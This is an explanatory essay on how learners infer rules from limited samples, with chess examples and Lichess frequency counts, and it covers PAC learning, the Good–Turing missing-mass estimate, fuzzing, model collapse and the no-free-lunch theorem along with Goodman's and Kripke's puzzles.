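# Learning rules from unrepresentative samples: why rarely used rules and unseen cases defeat learners

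## What does it mean to learn a rule from a sample?

Learning a rule from a sample means inferring it from a limited number of cases. A child does this when working out how English forms the past tense, and so does a spam filter trained on a million old emails. Philosophers know the step from cases to rule as the problem of induction. Since the 1980s, researchers in computational learning theory have also studied it mathematically, asking how often an inferred rule will be wrong and how many examples it takes to keep errors rare. The difficulty is that a rule applies to every case, while a sample contains only some of them. A hypothesis learner, meaning a person or program that picks from a set of candidate rules one that fits the examples it has seen, can be right about all of those examples and wrong about the next one.

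Chess is a convenient example because its official rules are published. The international chess federation, FIDE (2022), approved a version of the Laws of Chess that took effect in January 2023. The Laws can't cover every situation an arbiter may face, as their preface notes, but they fully specify how the pieces move. Suppose someone who has never read the Laws watches games at a chess club and tries to write down the rules.

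The physicist Richard Feynman used a watcher like this as an analogy for physics (transcript in ChessBase's *Feynman using chess to explain science*, 2015). His watcher gets only occasional glimpses of a corner of the board. He first notices that a lone bishop always stands on the same colour of square, and later works out that this is because bishops move diagonally. Then one day a king and a rook move together, which is castling, and the rules he has worked out don't allow for it. After a very long run of bishops keeping their colour, he also finds one on the other colour, because an opponent had captured the old bishop and a pawn had reached the far end of the board and become a new one.

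Each of the watcher's rules fitted everything he had seen up to then, so neither surprise came from carelessness. In *Learning Rules of Simplified Boardgames by Observing*, Björnsson gave a game-playing program the same task of learning a game's rules, mostly those for how the pieces move, by watching others play.

### The vocabulary

The target rule is the true rule the learner is trying to find, here the Laws of Chess. A case is one situation to which the rule gives an answer, here a position on the board and a proposed move, which is either legal or not. The sample is the n cases the watcher has observed. The rule he finally writes down is a hypothesis, one of many he could have written.

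Some cases turn up more often than others. In chess, White often opens by pushing the king's pawn two squares, while a club regular may never see a pawn become a bishop. The training distribution, D, gives the probability of each case turning up while the learner is learning. The watcher doesn't know D and sees only the cases drawn from it.

Error is then a matter of probability. If f is the target rule, g the learner's hypothesis and x a new random case from D,

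error(g) = Pr[ g(x) ≠ f(x) ].

This measure of error weights mistakes by how often they would matter, rather than counting them. A hypothesis can be wrong about billions of chess positions and still have an error close to zero if players hardly ever reach them, while a mistake about the starting position alone can give it a large error, because every game begins there. *Probably Approximately Correct Learning*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, points out that computing the error requires knowing D and the right answer for every case, and a learner typically knows neither.

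The error rate also depends on whether a single draw is a move or a whole game. Suppose a rule comes up in one game out of a hundred, and a game lasts eighty moves, counting both players. Someone who has missed that rule will misjudge something in one game per hundred, but only about one move in 8,000. Both figures describe the same missing rule, so an error rate means little unless we know whether it is per move or per game.

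### Probably approximately correct

The standard definition of success for such a learner goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable*, by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant (1984). The learned rule may be wrong on a small share of cases, and the learner may, with a small probability, fail to reach even that standard. People now call this probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

In its current form, which Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, sets out, the definition runs as follows. Fix a set of candidate rules, with the promise that the target rule is one of them. Choose two numbers between 0 and 1: the tolerated error ε and the failure probability δ. The learner receives random cases from D, each with its correct answer, and puts out a hypothesis g. It counts as a PAC learner for that set of rules if, whichever candidate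 is the target and whatever D happens to be,

Pr[ error(g) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

In this definition, the probability inside error(g) is over the next case, and the outer probability is over the training sample. Worrell explains in the lecture notes *Computational Learning Theory* that the outer one is needed because the learner may happen to draw an unrepresentative training set. There are also limits on computing time and the number of examples, and a theorem gives a sufficient number of examples under its own assumptions.

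Valiant's first version suits the chess watcher better in one respect. His learner could learn from positive examples alone, meaning cases where the answer is yes, and a person in a chess club sees almost nothing else, because the players make legal moves. Valiant also required that the learned rule never accept a case where the true answer is no. A chess learner that met this standard would never allow an illegal move. Its only mistakes would be to forbid legal moves, as the watcher does in both of the surprises in Feynman's story.

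Valiant also used one parameter, h, for both allowances. With h = 100, the learner had to have at least a 99% chance of missing no more than 1% of the positive cases. He remarked that two parameters would be more precise, and later writers adopted them.

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) explains ε and δ using a new customs official who wants to recognise smugglers on sight. During a training period, the official searches every traveller thoroughly, then settles on a rule based on things like hairstyle and nervousness. If identifying smugglers 80% of the time is acceptable, ε is 0.2. If the service wants to be 98% sure that one training period will produce an adequate rule, δ is 0.02.

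That reading of ε is looser than their own formula, which measures the chance of misjudging a random traveller, smuggler or not. Suppose one traveller in fifty is smuggling. An official who waves everybody through is then wrong about only 2% of travellers, well within the 20% tolerance, but catches no smugglers. So even when ε is small, a rule can meet the tolerance and still be wrong about every case of a kind that occurs less often than ε.

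### Why one allowance isn't enough

If ε were zero, the learner would have to be right about every case that could turn up, however rarely. Servedio observes that this may require seeing all possible instances, just to rule out very rare "corner cases". The watcher would have to stay in the club until someone promoted a pawn to a bishop, and no length of time guarantees that this will happen.

If δ were zero instead, the learner would have to succeed on every possible sample, including one in which all n cases are the same opening move. Such a sample is very improbable when n is reasonably large, but it is possible, and no learner could get the rules of chess from it. Angluin and Laird describe δ as a bound on the chance of getting "a wildly unrepresentative sample and drawing a ridiculous conclusion".

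The two allowances also differ in how much error they permit. Unless the sample is unlucky, the cases that the learner gets wrong have a total probability of at most ε. Unlucky samples occur with probability at most δ, but the definition sets no limit on the error they lead to, so the hypothesis may be wrong about even the most common cases.

Valiant separates the two with the example of an urn that holds a huge number of marbles of various kinds. Somebody takes out a small random sample to learn which kinds there are. If every marble were of a different kind, this would be hopeless. But if the number of kinds is limited, Valiant can give a sample size at which, with probability above 99%, the kinds in the sample account for all but 1% of the marbles in the urn. Here ε is the 1% of marbles whose kind is still unknown, and δ is the 1% chance that the sample leaves a larger share unknown.

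### The platypus

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, reviewing Valiant's later book on the subject in SIAM News (2013), illustrates both allowances with platypuses and echidnas. A learner sees a sample of individual animals, each correctly labelled "a mammal" or "not a mammal", and has to work out what makes an animal a mammal. The sample probably contains no platypuses or echidnas, so the learner might settle on the rule that a mammal has hair, is warm-blooded, suckles its young and bears live young. This rule wrongly excludes platypuses and echidnas, which lay eggs. But it is right about every other animal, and the learner will rarely meet the exceptions, so its error is well within ε and the rule is approximately correct.

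In Davis's second case the learner draws from the same population, and by a freak of chance every mammal in the sample is a platypus or an echidna. It would be reasonable to conclude from this that mammals lay eggs. That rule excludes cows, dogs, whales and people. It isn't approximately correct by any standard, and no sensible ε would accommodate it. All one can say is that samples like this are very rare, and that is what δ is for. (Readers who go to the review should know that Davis has the two Greek letters the other way round.)

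The learner's reasoning is equally good in both stories. It looks for what the mammals in its sample have in common, and finds it.

Davis adds a third case, a distribution in which 99.9% of the mammals are platypuses or echidnas. A learner there will very likely conclude that mammals lay eggs, and here the conclusion is approximately correct, because nearly every mammal in the distribution does lay eggs. Davis counts this as an elegant feature of the theory. Error is measured on the same distribution that supplies the sample, so the learner needs no prior assumptions about that distribution. However, this means that a rule is "approximately correct" only for the distribution the sample came from. On an ordinary farm, the egg-laying rule would be wrong about every mammal.

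### Unlucky, biased, or just rare

People tend to say of any learner that missed something that its sample was unrepresentative. The phrase covers three situations with different remedies.

An unlucky sample is a fair draw that happens to misrepresent its source. Suppose that players castle in half of the games at a club. A visitor watches ten games, sees no castling, and writes down that the king only ever moves one square at a time. The chance of seeing no castling in ten games is the same as the chance of ten heads in a row from a fair coin, which *Learnability* (2024), another set of lecture notes, puts at about one in a thousand. δ is the allowance for this kind of bad luck. The visitor can reduce the risk by watching more games, since each further game halves the chance of having seen no castling.

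A sample is biased when its source, or the way it was selected, makes it differ systematically from the cases that matter. Suppose the visitor watches endgame lessons instead, where the teacher sets up a few pieces on an otherwise empty board and the kings have already moved. Castling is then impossible, so the visitor never sees it, however many lessons they attend. The sample may match its source perfectly, and a larger one still won't help. ε and δ don't protect against this, because both refer to the training distribution, while the problem is in the deployment distribution, the probabilities with which cases turn up when the learned rule is in use. Servedio gives the example of an animal that learned in the savannah which plants are good to eat and then finds itself in a rain forest. Valiant (2013), in *Probably Approximately Correct*, includes the same limit in his account of the theory: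 if the world suddenly changes, one should neither expect nor require good generalisation.

A sample can be biased unintentionally, and in games the players alone can be enough to bias it. *Inducing game rules from varying quality game play* (2020) describes earlier experiments in which programs inferred a game's rules from players who moved at random, and compares such play with that of Sancho, the program that won a 2014 competition in general game playing. Both sets of games follow the same rules, but different positions come up because a strong player avoids situations that a random player blunders into.

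Even specialists confuse bad luck with bias. Angluin and Laird's example of an unlikely bad outcome is a sudden, temporary drop in the local value of smuggled goods, which makes the mix of travellers abnormal while a customs official is training. But their δ covers chance in independent draws from one fixed distribution, and a price drop changes the distribution. Searching ten times as many travellers that week would make an unlucky draw much less likely, but it wouldn't correct for the effect of the price drop. Their other caveat, that the rule might not apply to customs traffic elsewhere in the country, also concerns a change in distribution.

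That leaves the rule that is too rare for a sample of the given size. Its rule frequency, r, is the chance that one random draw, either a case or a whole game, brings the rule into play. Suppose a pawn becomes a bishop in one game out of 100,000, and the watcher sees a thousand games. About 99 out of 100 fair samples of that size will contain no such game. Nothing is wrong with these samples, because zero in a thousand is as close to the true frequency as a thousand games can get. A sample that does contain such a game is less accurate, since it makes the event look at least a hundred times as common as it is. The gap left by the missing rule counts toward ε. Watching more games would eventually close it, but that would take hundreds of thousands of games, and asking somebody may be quicker.

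Rarity in this sense depends on the sample size, n. In ten million games, the same promotion would appear about a hundred times, and nobody would call it missing. Rarity also depends on the source of the sample, so a rare rule can become a case of bias when the learner moves to a different setting. Strong players usually resign once they see that a pawn will get through, so someone who has watched only masters will have recorded few promotions. That gap matters little among masters, but if the same person runs a children's tournament, where nobody resigns, they will often have to say what a pawn may become.

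## How likely is a sample to miss a rule, and can the learner tell?

### One rare rule

If a rule comes into play in a fraction r of games, the chance that a single game passes without it is 1 − r. When the games are independent draws from one source, these chances multiply, and the chance that n games all pass without it is

(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn).

The approximation errs on the safe side, because 1 − x is never more than e^(−x). Setting it equal to δ gives the number of games a learner needs to see the rule at least once with probability 1 − δ:

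n ≈ ln(1/δ) / r.

For a 95% chance of seeing the rule at least once, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the learner needs about three times the average wait of 1/r games. Raising the chance from 95% to 99.75% only doubles the sample, but a rule ten times as rare takes ten times as many games.

The free chess site Lichess publishes its games, so anyone can count how often players actually use a rare rule. In the site's forum thread *The prevalence of underpromotion to rook or bishop*, a player reports searching all 10,680,708 rated standard games from January 2017 and finding 5,035 in which a pawn became a bishop. That is about one game in 2,100, far more than the one in 100,000 supposed earlier. At this rate, a sample of 1,000 games has a 62% chance of containing no such promotion, and a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance. A learner needs roughly 6,400 games for a 95% chance of seeing one.

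The player wasn't sure that one month was representative, but a much larger count gave a similar result. In *rarest move in chess*, the programmer paralogical went through 5.16 billion Lichess games from July 2014 to December 2023 and found one promotion to a bishop per 2,070 games.

According to the forum player's spot checks, most of these promotions are jokes, made in positions where the choice of piece no longer matters. A learner can see that a promotion is legal from a joke just as well as from a serious move, but has far fewer examples of when it is *useful*. The player checked more than fifty of the games and found two in which the promotion made sense. So r depends on which rule the learner is trying to learn, even when the move is the same.

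Castling, by contrast, happens in almost every game. In a collection of over 650,000 tournament games, Olson, in *A data-driven exploration of the evolution of chess*, found that at least one player castled in more than 96% of games between 1850 and 2014. Three games would almost always be enough to see it once. But players can castle on either side of the board, and they castle queenside much less often. *I Analyzed 14 Million Chess Games*, a blog post on a project by Benny Rubanov and a friend, gives separate counts for the two sides. It also gives a count for en passant captures, in which a pawn takes an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares as if it had advanced only one.

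The table shows the chance, calculated from these counts, that a sample contains no example of a rule. The last row uses the January 2017 count, and the others use the 14 million games. The calculation treats every event as if it happened in a separate game, which makes the rules look slightly more frequent than they are.

| Rule | Games per occurrence | Missed in 10 games | Missed in 100 | Missed in 1,000 | Missed in 10,000 |
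|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White castles kingside | 1.5 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| White castles queenside | 8 | 27% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Capture en passant | 67 | 86% | 22% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Promotion to rook | 410 | 98% | 78% | 9% | under 0.01% |
| Promotion to knight | 920 | 99% | 90% | 34% | under 0.01% |
| Promotion to bishop | 2,121 | 99.5% | 95% | 62% | 0.9% |

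The en passant row is the least certain. A smaller count from the same project, *Games analyzed*, covers November 2013 and has 12,961 such captures in 448,306 games, or one per 35 games. Promotions to a bishop are also about twice as common there. The site's players may have changed, or one of the programs may miscount (the November output also lists no games without castling, which is hard to believe). The difference matters because r is in the exponent, so doubling r roughly squares the chance of a miss. At the higher rate, a sample of 100 games would miss en passant about 5% of the time instead of 22%.

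A learner can miss a rule even when the sample contains it. Standard chess notation has no special mark for en passant captures, as programmers pointed out in the forum thread *Some statistics about promotions and underpromotions*. One of them wrote a search pattern to find these captures in lists of moves, then had to fix it because it also matched ordinary captures. A learner who reads move lists without following the board could likewise overlook an en passant capture. The figures above are therefore lower bounds on what a learner can expect to miss.

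### Many rare rules

With several rules of frequencies r₁, r₂ and so on, the expected number missed is the sum of their separate chances:

Σ (1 − rᵢ)^n.

After 1,000 games, the probabilities that the three unusual promotions have not yet appeared are 0.09, 0.34 and 0.62. These add up to 1.05, so someone who watches 1,000 games will miss about one of the three on average.

Some rules will probably be missing even when each of them is likely to turn up. Take a game with 200 special rules and a sample large enough to show any given one with probability 98%. The learner should expect to miss four. If the rules come up independently, the chance of seeing all 200 is under 2%. To have a 1 − δ chance of seeing every one of m equally rare rules, it is enough to take

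n ≈ ln(m/δ) / r.

For 200 rules and δ = 5%, the logarithm is 8.3, compared with 3.0 for a single rule, so covering all 200 requires a sample nearly three times as large.

The lecture notes *Learnability* use this argument to prove that a simple learner is probably approximately correct. Their learner starts out with every restriction that might apply, k of them in all, and strikes one out whenever a permitted case breaks it. Its errors all come from restrictions that it should have struck out but hasn't. If each of those would meet a counterexample in at most ε/k of cases, their combined error is at most ε. Making it unlikely that any worse restriction survives takes

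n ≥ (k/ε) (ln k + ln(1/δ)).

With four yes-or-no features there are eight possible restrictions, and for ε = δ = 1% the formula gives about 5,350 examples. (The notes say 17, which doesn't follow from their own formula.)

A missed rule only adds to the error when it comes up. After n draws, a rule with probability r adds, on average, r(1 − r)^n to the probability that the next case is of a kind absent from the sample. This is largest when r is about 1/n, where it is about 0.37/n. More frequent rules are usually in the sample already, and rarer ones rarely come up. After 1,000 draws, no single rule adds more than about 0.04% on average. Many rare rules together can add far more. If there are a thousand kinds of case, each with a probability of one in a thousand, the next draw has, on average, a 37% chance of being of a kind absent from the sample.

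The length of the tail depends on how finely the cases are divided. In a sample of 342 billion moves, paralogical found 21,373 different ways of writing a move, about 72% of those that chess notation allows, but only 51% for bishop moves. A similar count on Lichess's forum, *how many moves are there in chess*, found about 6,300 in 3.56 million games, using a different notation, and gave that total only as a lower bound. Someone who understands that bishops move diagonally doesn't need to see every diagonal, let alone every diagonal ending in checkmate, so these gaps don't mean that half the rules for bishops are missing. But a learner that only memorised permitted moves would have gaps even after five billion games.

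### Games that come in clumps

The formula (1 − r)^n assumes that games are independent. Games from one tournament or one group of friends share players and habits, so a thousand of them may be only as informative as a few hundred independent ones.

Suppose that one player in a hundred promotes to a bishop as a joke in 5% of games, and nobody else ever does. The promotion then happens in one game in 2,000 overall, and a sample of a thousand independent games would miss it 61% of the time. If the watcher instead follows 20 players for 50 games each, probably none of them makes the joke, and the chance of missing it rises to 83%. For finding this rule, those thousand games are worth about 370 independent ones.

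When rules vary by city, all the games in one city can count as a single draw. The chess historian Edward Winter, in *En passant (Chess)*, quotes a London treatise of 1808 that gives the en passant rule and adds that it doesn't apply in Italy, where a pawn may pass without being captured. A visitor to the clubs of Naples would have seen no en passant captures, however many games he watched. If a fraction q of cities play by a rule and the learner visits c of them at random, the chance of missing it is at least (1 − q)^c, regardless of how many games he watches in each. With q = 90% and a single city, that chance is at least 10%. A learner who picked Naples at random from the cities he cares about was unlucky, and visiting one more city will probably show him the rule, but one who lives in Naples and never leaves has a biased sample.

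### What singletons show

A learner can estimate how much its sample is missing in total from the number of singletons, the kinds of case that appear exactly once. It can't detect a particular gap this way, since a thousand chess games without a promotion to a bishop look normal. *Learnability* states flatly that there is no way of knowing whether one has an unrepresentative sample, but this is true only of particular gaps.

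The statistician I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. It puts the missing mass, the total probability of all the kinds of case absent from the sample, at

(number of singletons) / n.

*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) derives this estimate by leaving out each draw in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the other n − 1. If it doesn't, that draw would have been a surprise. The surprises are exactly the singletons, so their share of the sample estimates how often the next draw will be a surprise.

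On average, the estimate is exactly right for a sample of n − 1. A sample of n misses slightly less, so the estimate runs a little high, by at most 1/n. Written out, with every draw belonging to exactly one kind,

average estimate = Σ rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)^(n−1), average missing mass = Σ rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)^n.

The counts from the 14 million Lichess games let us check an estimate against the truth. Suppose a learner draws 40 special moves at random from those games and gets 30 kingside castlings, six queenside castlings, three promotions to a queen and one capture en passant. There is one singleton, so the estimate is 1/40, or 2.5%. The missing kinds are promotions to a rook, knight or bishop, which make up 0.23% of special moves, so the estimate is ten times too high. If the learner had drawn another kingside castling instead of the en passant capture, there would be no singletons and the estimate would be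 zero, but the true missing mass would be 1.1%, because en passant would be missing too. Both estimates are badly off, even though the estimate and the true missing mass each average about 1.0% over all samples of 40.

This problem affects any use of the estimate as a guarantee. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose that software developers use it to decide whether a program is ready for release. Each draw is one test user's encounter with a bug, and the result is an estimate of the chance that the next encounter will be with a bug nobody has reported. They describe it as a conservative upper bound, since some singletons are common bugs that happened to turn up only once. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs, the estimate after 25 reports averages 29.3%, slightly above the average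 true chance of 27.7%. But it is at or above the true chance in only 53% of individual samples of that size, and in 57% of samples of 50 reports. A developer has only one sample, so a bound that holds only on average offers little protection.

The developer also has to count duplicate reports separately. Merging them, as bug trackers usually do, leaves each bug appearing only once and raises the estimate to 100%.

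For n draws, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass has a worst-case mean squared error between 0.608/n and 0.617/n, and no other method can get its worst case below 0.25/n, according to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017). With 1,000 draws, the typical error in the worst case is therefore about 2.5 percentage points for Good–Turing and at least 1.6 for any other method. The missing mass is also fairly stable from sample to sample. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which applies the estimate to facts that appear only once in a model's training data, uses a bound of e^(−ε²n) on the chance that the missing mass differs from its average by more than ε in a given direction.

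An error of 2.5 points is tolerable if a third of all cases are missing, but it makes the estimate useless if the true figure is one in a thousand. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no method can estimate the missing mass with a small relative error for every possible source, however large the sample, so some assumption about the source is unavoidable. For long-tailed sources whose frequencies fall off as a power law, *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that the Good–Turing estimate improves with n at very nearly the best possible rate. The estimate is therefore most trustworthy when a lot is missing, and least trustworthy when the learner has seen almost everything and wants to know about the last few rules.

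### When something has never turned up

A learner who already has a particular rule in mind can use a simpler method. Suppose someone has heard that a pawn may become a bishop, watches n games and never sees it happen. The largest r that would still leave a 5% chance of this solves (1 − r)^n = 0.05, which gives

r ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 games without a promotion to a bishop, the learner can be 95% confident that it happens in fewer than about one game in 333. The true figure on Lichess, one in 2,100, is well below that limit. The 95% describes the method, in that if the rule came up more often than 3/n, fewer than one sample in twenty would miss it. The same arithmetic gives the number of crash-free test miles a self-driving car needs to show that its crash rate is below a given limit.

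The bound applies to one rule named in advance, not to everything the learner hasn't seen. If every draw in a sample is of a different kind, each unseen kind might well have a probability below 3/n, but the Good–Turing estimate of their combined probability would be 100%.

With either method, a learner can find that 2% of the next cases will be new, but not which cases they are or whether the moves in them are legal. Both methods also assume that the next case comes from the same source as the sample. The rule of three would have given our visitor to Naples an ever tighter bound on the frequency of en passant, but that bound would have been correct only for Naples and of no use in London.

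### Random tests of software

Software testing is one of the few fields where people use these estimates often enough to have learned where they fail. In fuzzing, a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of random inputs to another program and waits for it to crash. Baez (2025) notes in *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* that a campaign that finds nothing doesn't guarantee that there are no bugs. The computer scientist Marcel Böhme treated bugs as species to be discovered and inputs as the animals a biologist happens to catch. According to Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, he used the singleton estimate to bound the risk that a campaign has missed a bug, and so to decide when to stop it.

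However, many fuzzers use earlier results to choose later inputs. A greybox fuzzer keeps the inputs that reached new parts of the program and varies them, so its later inputs come from a different distribution than its earlier ones, which breaks the assumption of a fixed source. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites work showing that existing estimates significantly understate the remaining risk in such campaigns. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes checking for problems by changing the unit of sampling and seeing whether the estimate changes. A chess watcher could do the same by counting moves first and then whole games.

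Baez instead uses the statistics of extreme values. His fuzzers look for pairs of similar inputs on which a program behaves as differently as possible, since a large difference may leak secret information. The method extrapolates from the largest differences found so far to those a longer campaign might find. Unlike singletons, it can estimate how bad an unseen case could be, but only on a scale the tester has already chosen.

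A fuzzer also draws its inputs from a distribution that has little to do with how people use the program. This is Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas's main objection, because a bug that random inputs almost never trigger might be on the sign-in screen. They propose sampling real users instead. They argue that this also covers bugs hidden behind other bugs, since users can reach the hidden bug only by getting past the first, which is at least as common. But this holds only for the program as tested. Developers fix the bugs that testers report, and every fix may let users into parts of the program that no tester reached. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas rightly call their estimate a snapshot, which limits how far the bound applies to the repaired version that people will use.

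### When one learner's output is the next one's sample

A larger sample no longer helps when a learner takes its examples from another learner who has missed the rule. Suppose the chess watcher sees a thousand games without a promotion to a bishop, then teaches his pupils that the move is illegal. His pupils never promote to a bishop, so for anyone who learns by watching them, r is zero and the chance of missing the rule, (1 − 0)^n, is 1 for every n.

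The rule can also die out when no learner forbids anything and each one copies the frequencies it has seen. A learner who sees a promotion once in 1,000 games then makes it at that rate, and the next learner, who also sees 1,000 games, has a 37% chance of never seeing it. The expected frequency stays the same across generations, because samples that overstate it offset those that understate it. But the frequency in any one chain can rise or fall, and once it reaches zero it stays there. If the promotion starts at one game in 2,121 and each generation sees 1,000 games, it has disappeared from 62% of chains after the first sample, 74% after the second, 86% after the fifth and 92% after the tenth.

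Generative models, which produce text or images resembling their training data, can go through the same process, since their output ends up on the web and in later training sets. This is called model collapse, and Shumailov and colleagues made it widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024). According to the summary of this research in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), training on the output of earlier models wears away the tails of the distribution and reduces its diversity. *SynthSentry* (2026) describes an analysis in which collapse mainly affects rare cases, cutting off the long tail instead of shrinking everything evenly.

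In a reply the same year, *Is model collapse inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues proposed adding synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it. According to Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, several studies have since found that accumulating data prevents complete collapse, at least when the models are fitted bell curves or diffusion models, a common kind of image generator. In chess, if the first thousand games contain a promotion to a bishop and every later learner studies those games too, every learner will see the example. But if the original games never contained a rule, only fresh games from the club can supply it.

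More recent work agrees that collapse occurs when each generation trains only on the output of the last. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that this is unavoidable for bell curves, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. Results conflict when real and synthetic data are mixed. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, while *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) lists studies in which mixing did serious harm, did none, or helped. The outcome seems to depend on how good the first model was, how much real data remains, and how the sample grows over time.

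Researchers disagree partly because they define collapse differently. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as error much larger than the model would have had with the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a chess model that had lost the rule allowing promotion to a bishop would not have collapsed, because its average error would hardly change.

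Zhang and colleagues show that counting the rare cases can be misleading too. They retrained small image generators for six rounds, mixing fresh real examples with the previous model's output and deliberately disturbing some of that output. In a test on pictures of clothing and accessories, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags after the last round, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The disturbance had pushed other items into the classifier's "bag" category and made the bags themselves less typical, so the total didn't show the loss.

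They also tried to predict such losses without running the whole chain, by measuring the effect of one round of training and calculating the rest. In two-dimensional test problems, the predicted risk of losing the typical cases was off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points for nine of the ten kinds of model they tried. It was off by 16 points for the tenth, a standard version of an image-generation method called DDIM, because that model's behaviour kept drifting from round to round.

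## What does a learner assume about cases it has never seen?

A sample can suggest how much is missing from it, but not the right answers for the missing cases, so the learner has to supply those itself. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use bowls of oatmeal to show why. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, so there are 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl. A rule labels each kind tasty or not tasty, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

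Suppose a learner has tried six of the eight kinds and found none of them tasty. Each tasting halved the number of rules that still fit, leaving four. If the untried kinds are the two that are both hot and bright, the four rules are these:

| Kind of bowl | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six kinds tried | not tasty | not tasty | not tasty | not tasty |
| Hot, bright, not reeking | not tasty | not tasty | tasty | tasty |
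| Hot, bright, reeking | not tasty | tasty | not tasty | tasty |

The four rules give the same answers for every kind the learner has tasted, and together they cover every possible combination of answers for the two untried kinds. A learner that settles on Rule 1 is right about both untried kinds if the target is Rule 1, one of them if it is Rule 2 or Rule 3, and neither if it is Rule 4. The tally is the same for the other three choices. Eating the six familiar kinds again, even a thousand times, would not eliminate any of the four rules.

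### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in several versions in the 1990s, extends this tally to every learner. In its simplest form, there is a finite number of cases, each with a yes-or-no answer. Take any method that turns a sample into a rule g, and any set of observed cases S that leaves out at least one case. Then, giving every possible target rule f the same weight,

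average over all f of (share of cases outside S where g(x) ≠ f(x)) = 1/2.

For any unseen case, the rules that fit the sample can be paired so that the two rules in each pair disagree on that case and agree on all others. Any guess about that case is therefore right for exactly half of the rules. Averaged over all these rules, a method that predicts the opposite of every pattern in its sample does as well on unseen cases as one that continues the patterns.

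The theorem concerns only errors on unseen cases, so a learner that does no better than a coin toss on them can still have a small error in the PAC sense if those cases are rare.

Critics have mostly objected to the equal weights. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald report, Rao and colleagues pointed out in 1995 that a uniform average over all rules makes each unseen case a fair coin toss whatever the learner has observed, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Nearly all of the rules in that average have no pattern. For chess, they would include games nobody plays, in which a separate coin toss decided whether each move was legal in each position.

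Wolpert agreed that real problems aren't uniformly distributed, but argued that anyone who relies on this has to justify some other distribution, since a different choice could just as easily favour a rival method. In his later restatement, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), a learner's performance depends on an inner product between two vectors indexed by all the possible target rules, or roughly on how well the learner's guesses line up with the rules that actually occur. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert never justified the uniform distribution either, or even the idea that target rules have a probability distribution.

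They seem right about that, but a weaker result holds without any average. Every learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. In a textbook version that they cite, if the sample covers at most half of the possible cases, every learner has some target on which its expected error is above 1/4, even though another learner would make no errors on it.

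Every learner needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another when both fit the sample. PAC learning has a built-in bias, the assumption that the target rule is among the candidates. Someone learning chess by watching games might assume that a piece moves the same way wherever it stands. This is right for bishops but wrong for pawns, which may advance two squares only from where they start.

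### Grue and quus

David Hume raised the same difficulty in the eighteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*. He argued that logic can't prove that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and that experience can't either, because any argument from experience already assumes they do.

Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" shows that assuming the future will resemble the past wouldn't be enough, because it could do so in many ways. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), an object is *grue* if it is green and examined before some future time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but they disagree about every emerald not examined before t.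 Similarly, all the chess games on record fit the rule that bishops move diagonally until 2050 and like rooks from then on.

Whether the definition of a color word mentions a time depends on which words the speaker learned first, so that mention isn't a good reason to reject "grue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before t, otherwise green) would define green as "grue if examined before t, otherwise bleen".

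Saul Kripke's version, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), concerns addition. He defines a function called *quus*:

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. Kripke's sceptic objects that by "plus" the person has always meant "quus", a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so the answer should be 5. The person's past sums fit both functions. The sceptic goes further than Goodman by asking what fact about the person could make it true that they meant addition. But someone trying to learn the function from those past sums has the same problem Goodman described.

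Real rules can look as contrived as these two examples, which a sensible learner would dismiss. In chess, a pawn normally captures a piece diagonally in front of it. Under the en passant rule, it may also capture a pawn beside it, but only if that pawn advanced two squares on the previous move. A learner that dismisses quus for having an arbitrary exception has the same reason to dismiss en passant.

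The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on formal learning theory gives a defence of "green" that doesn't depend on which word is more natural. Suppose emeralds are either all green or all grue for some t. A learner that guesses "green" until a blue emerald turns up will settle on the truth either way. A learner that always predicts an imminent switch to blue will never settle on the truth if all emeralds are green. However, the first learner can never be sure that it has finished, and the entry notes that the same reasoning favours "grue" under some other assumptions about what is possible. For the chess watcher, this means only that a wrong guess will be corrected after the surprise.

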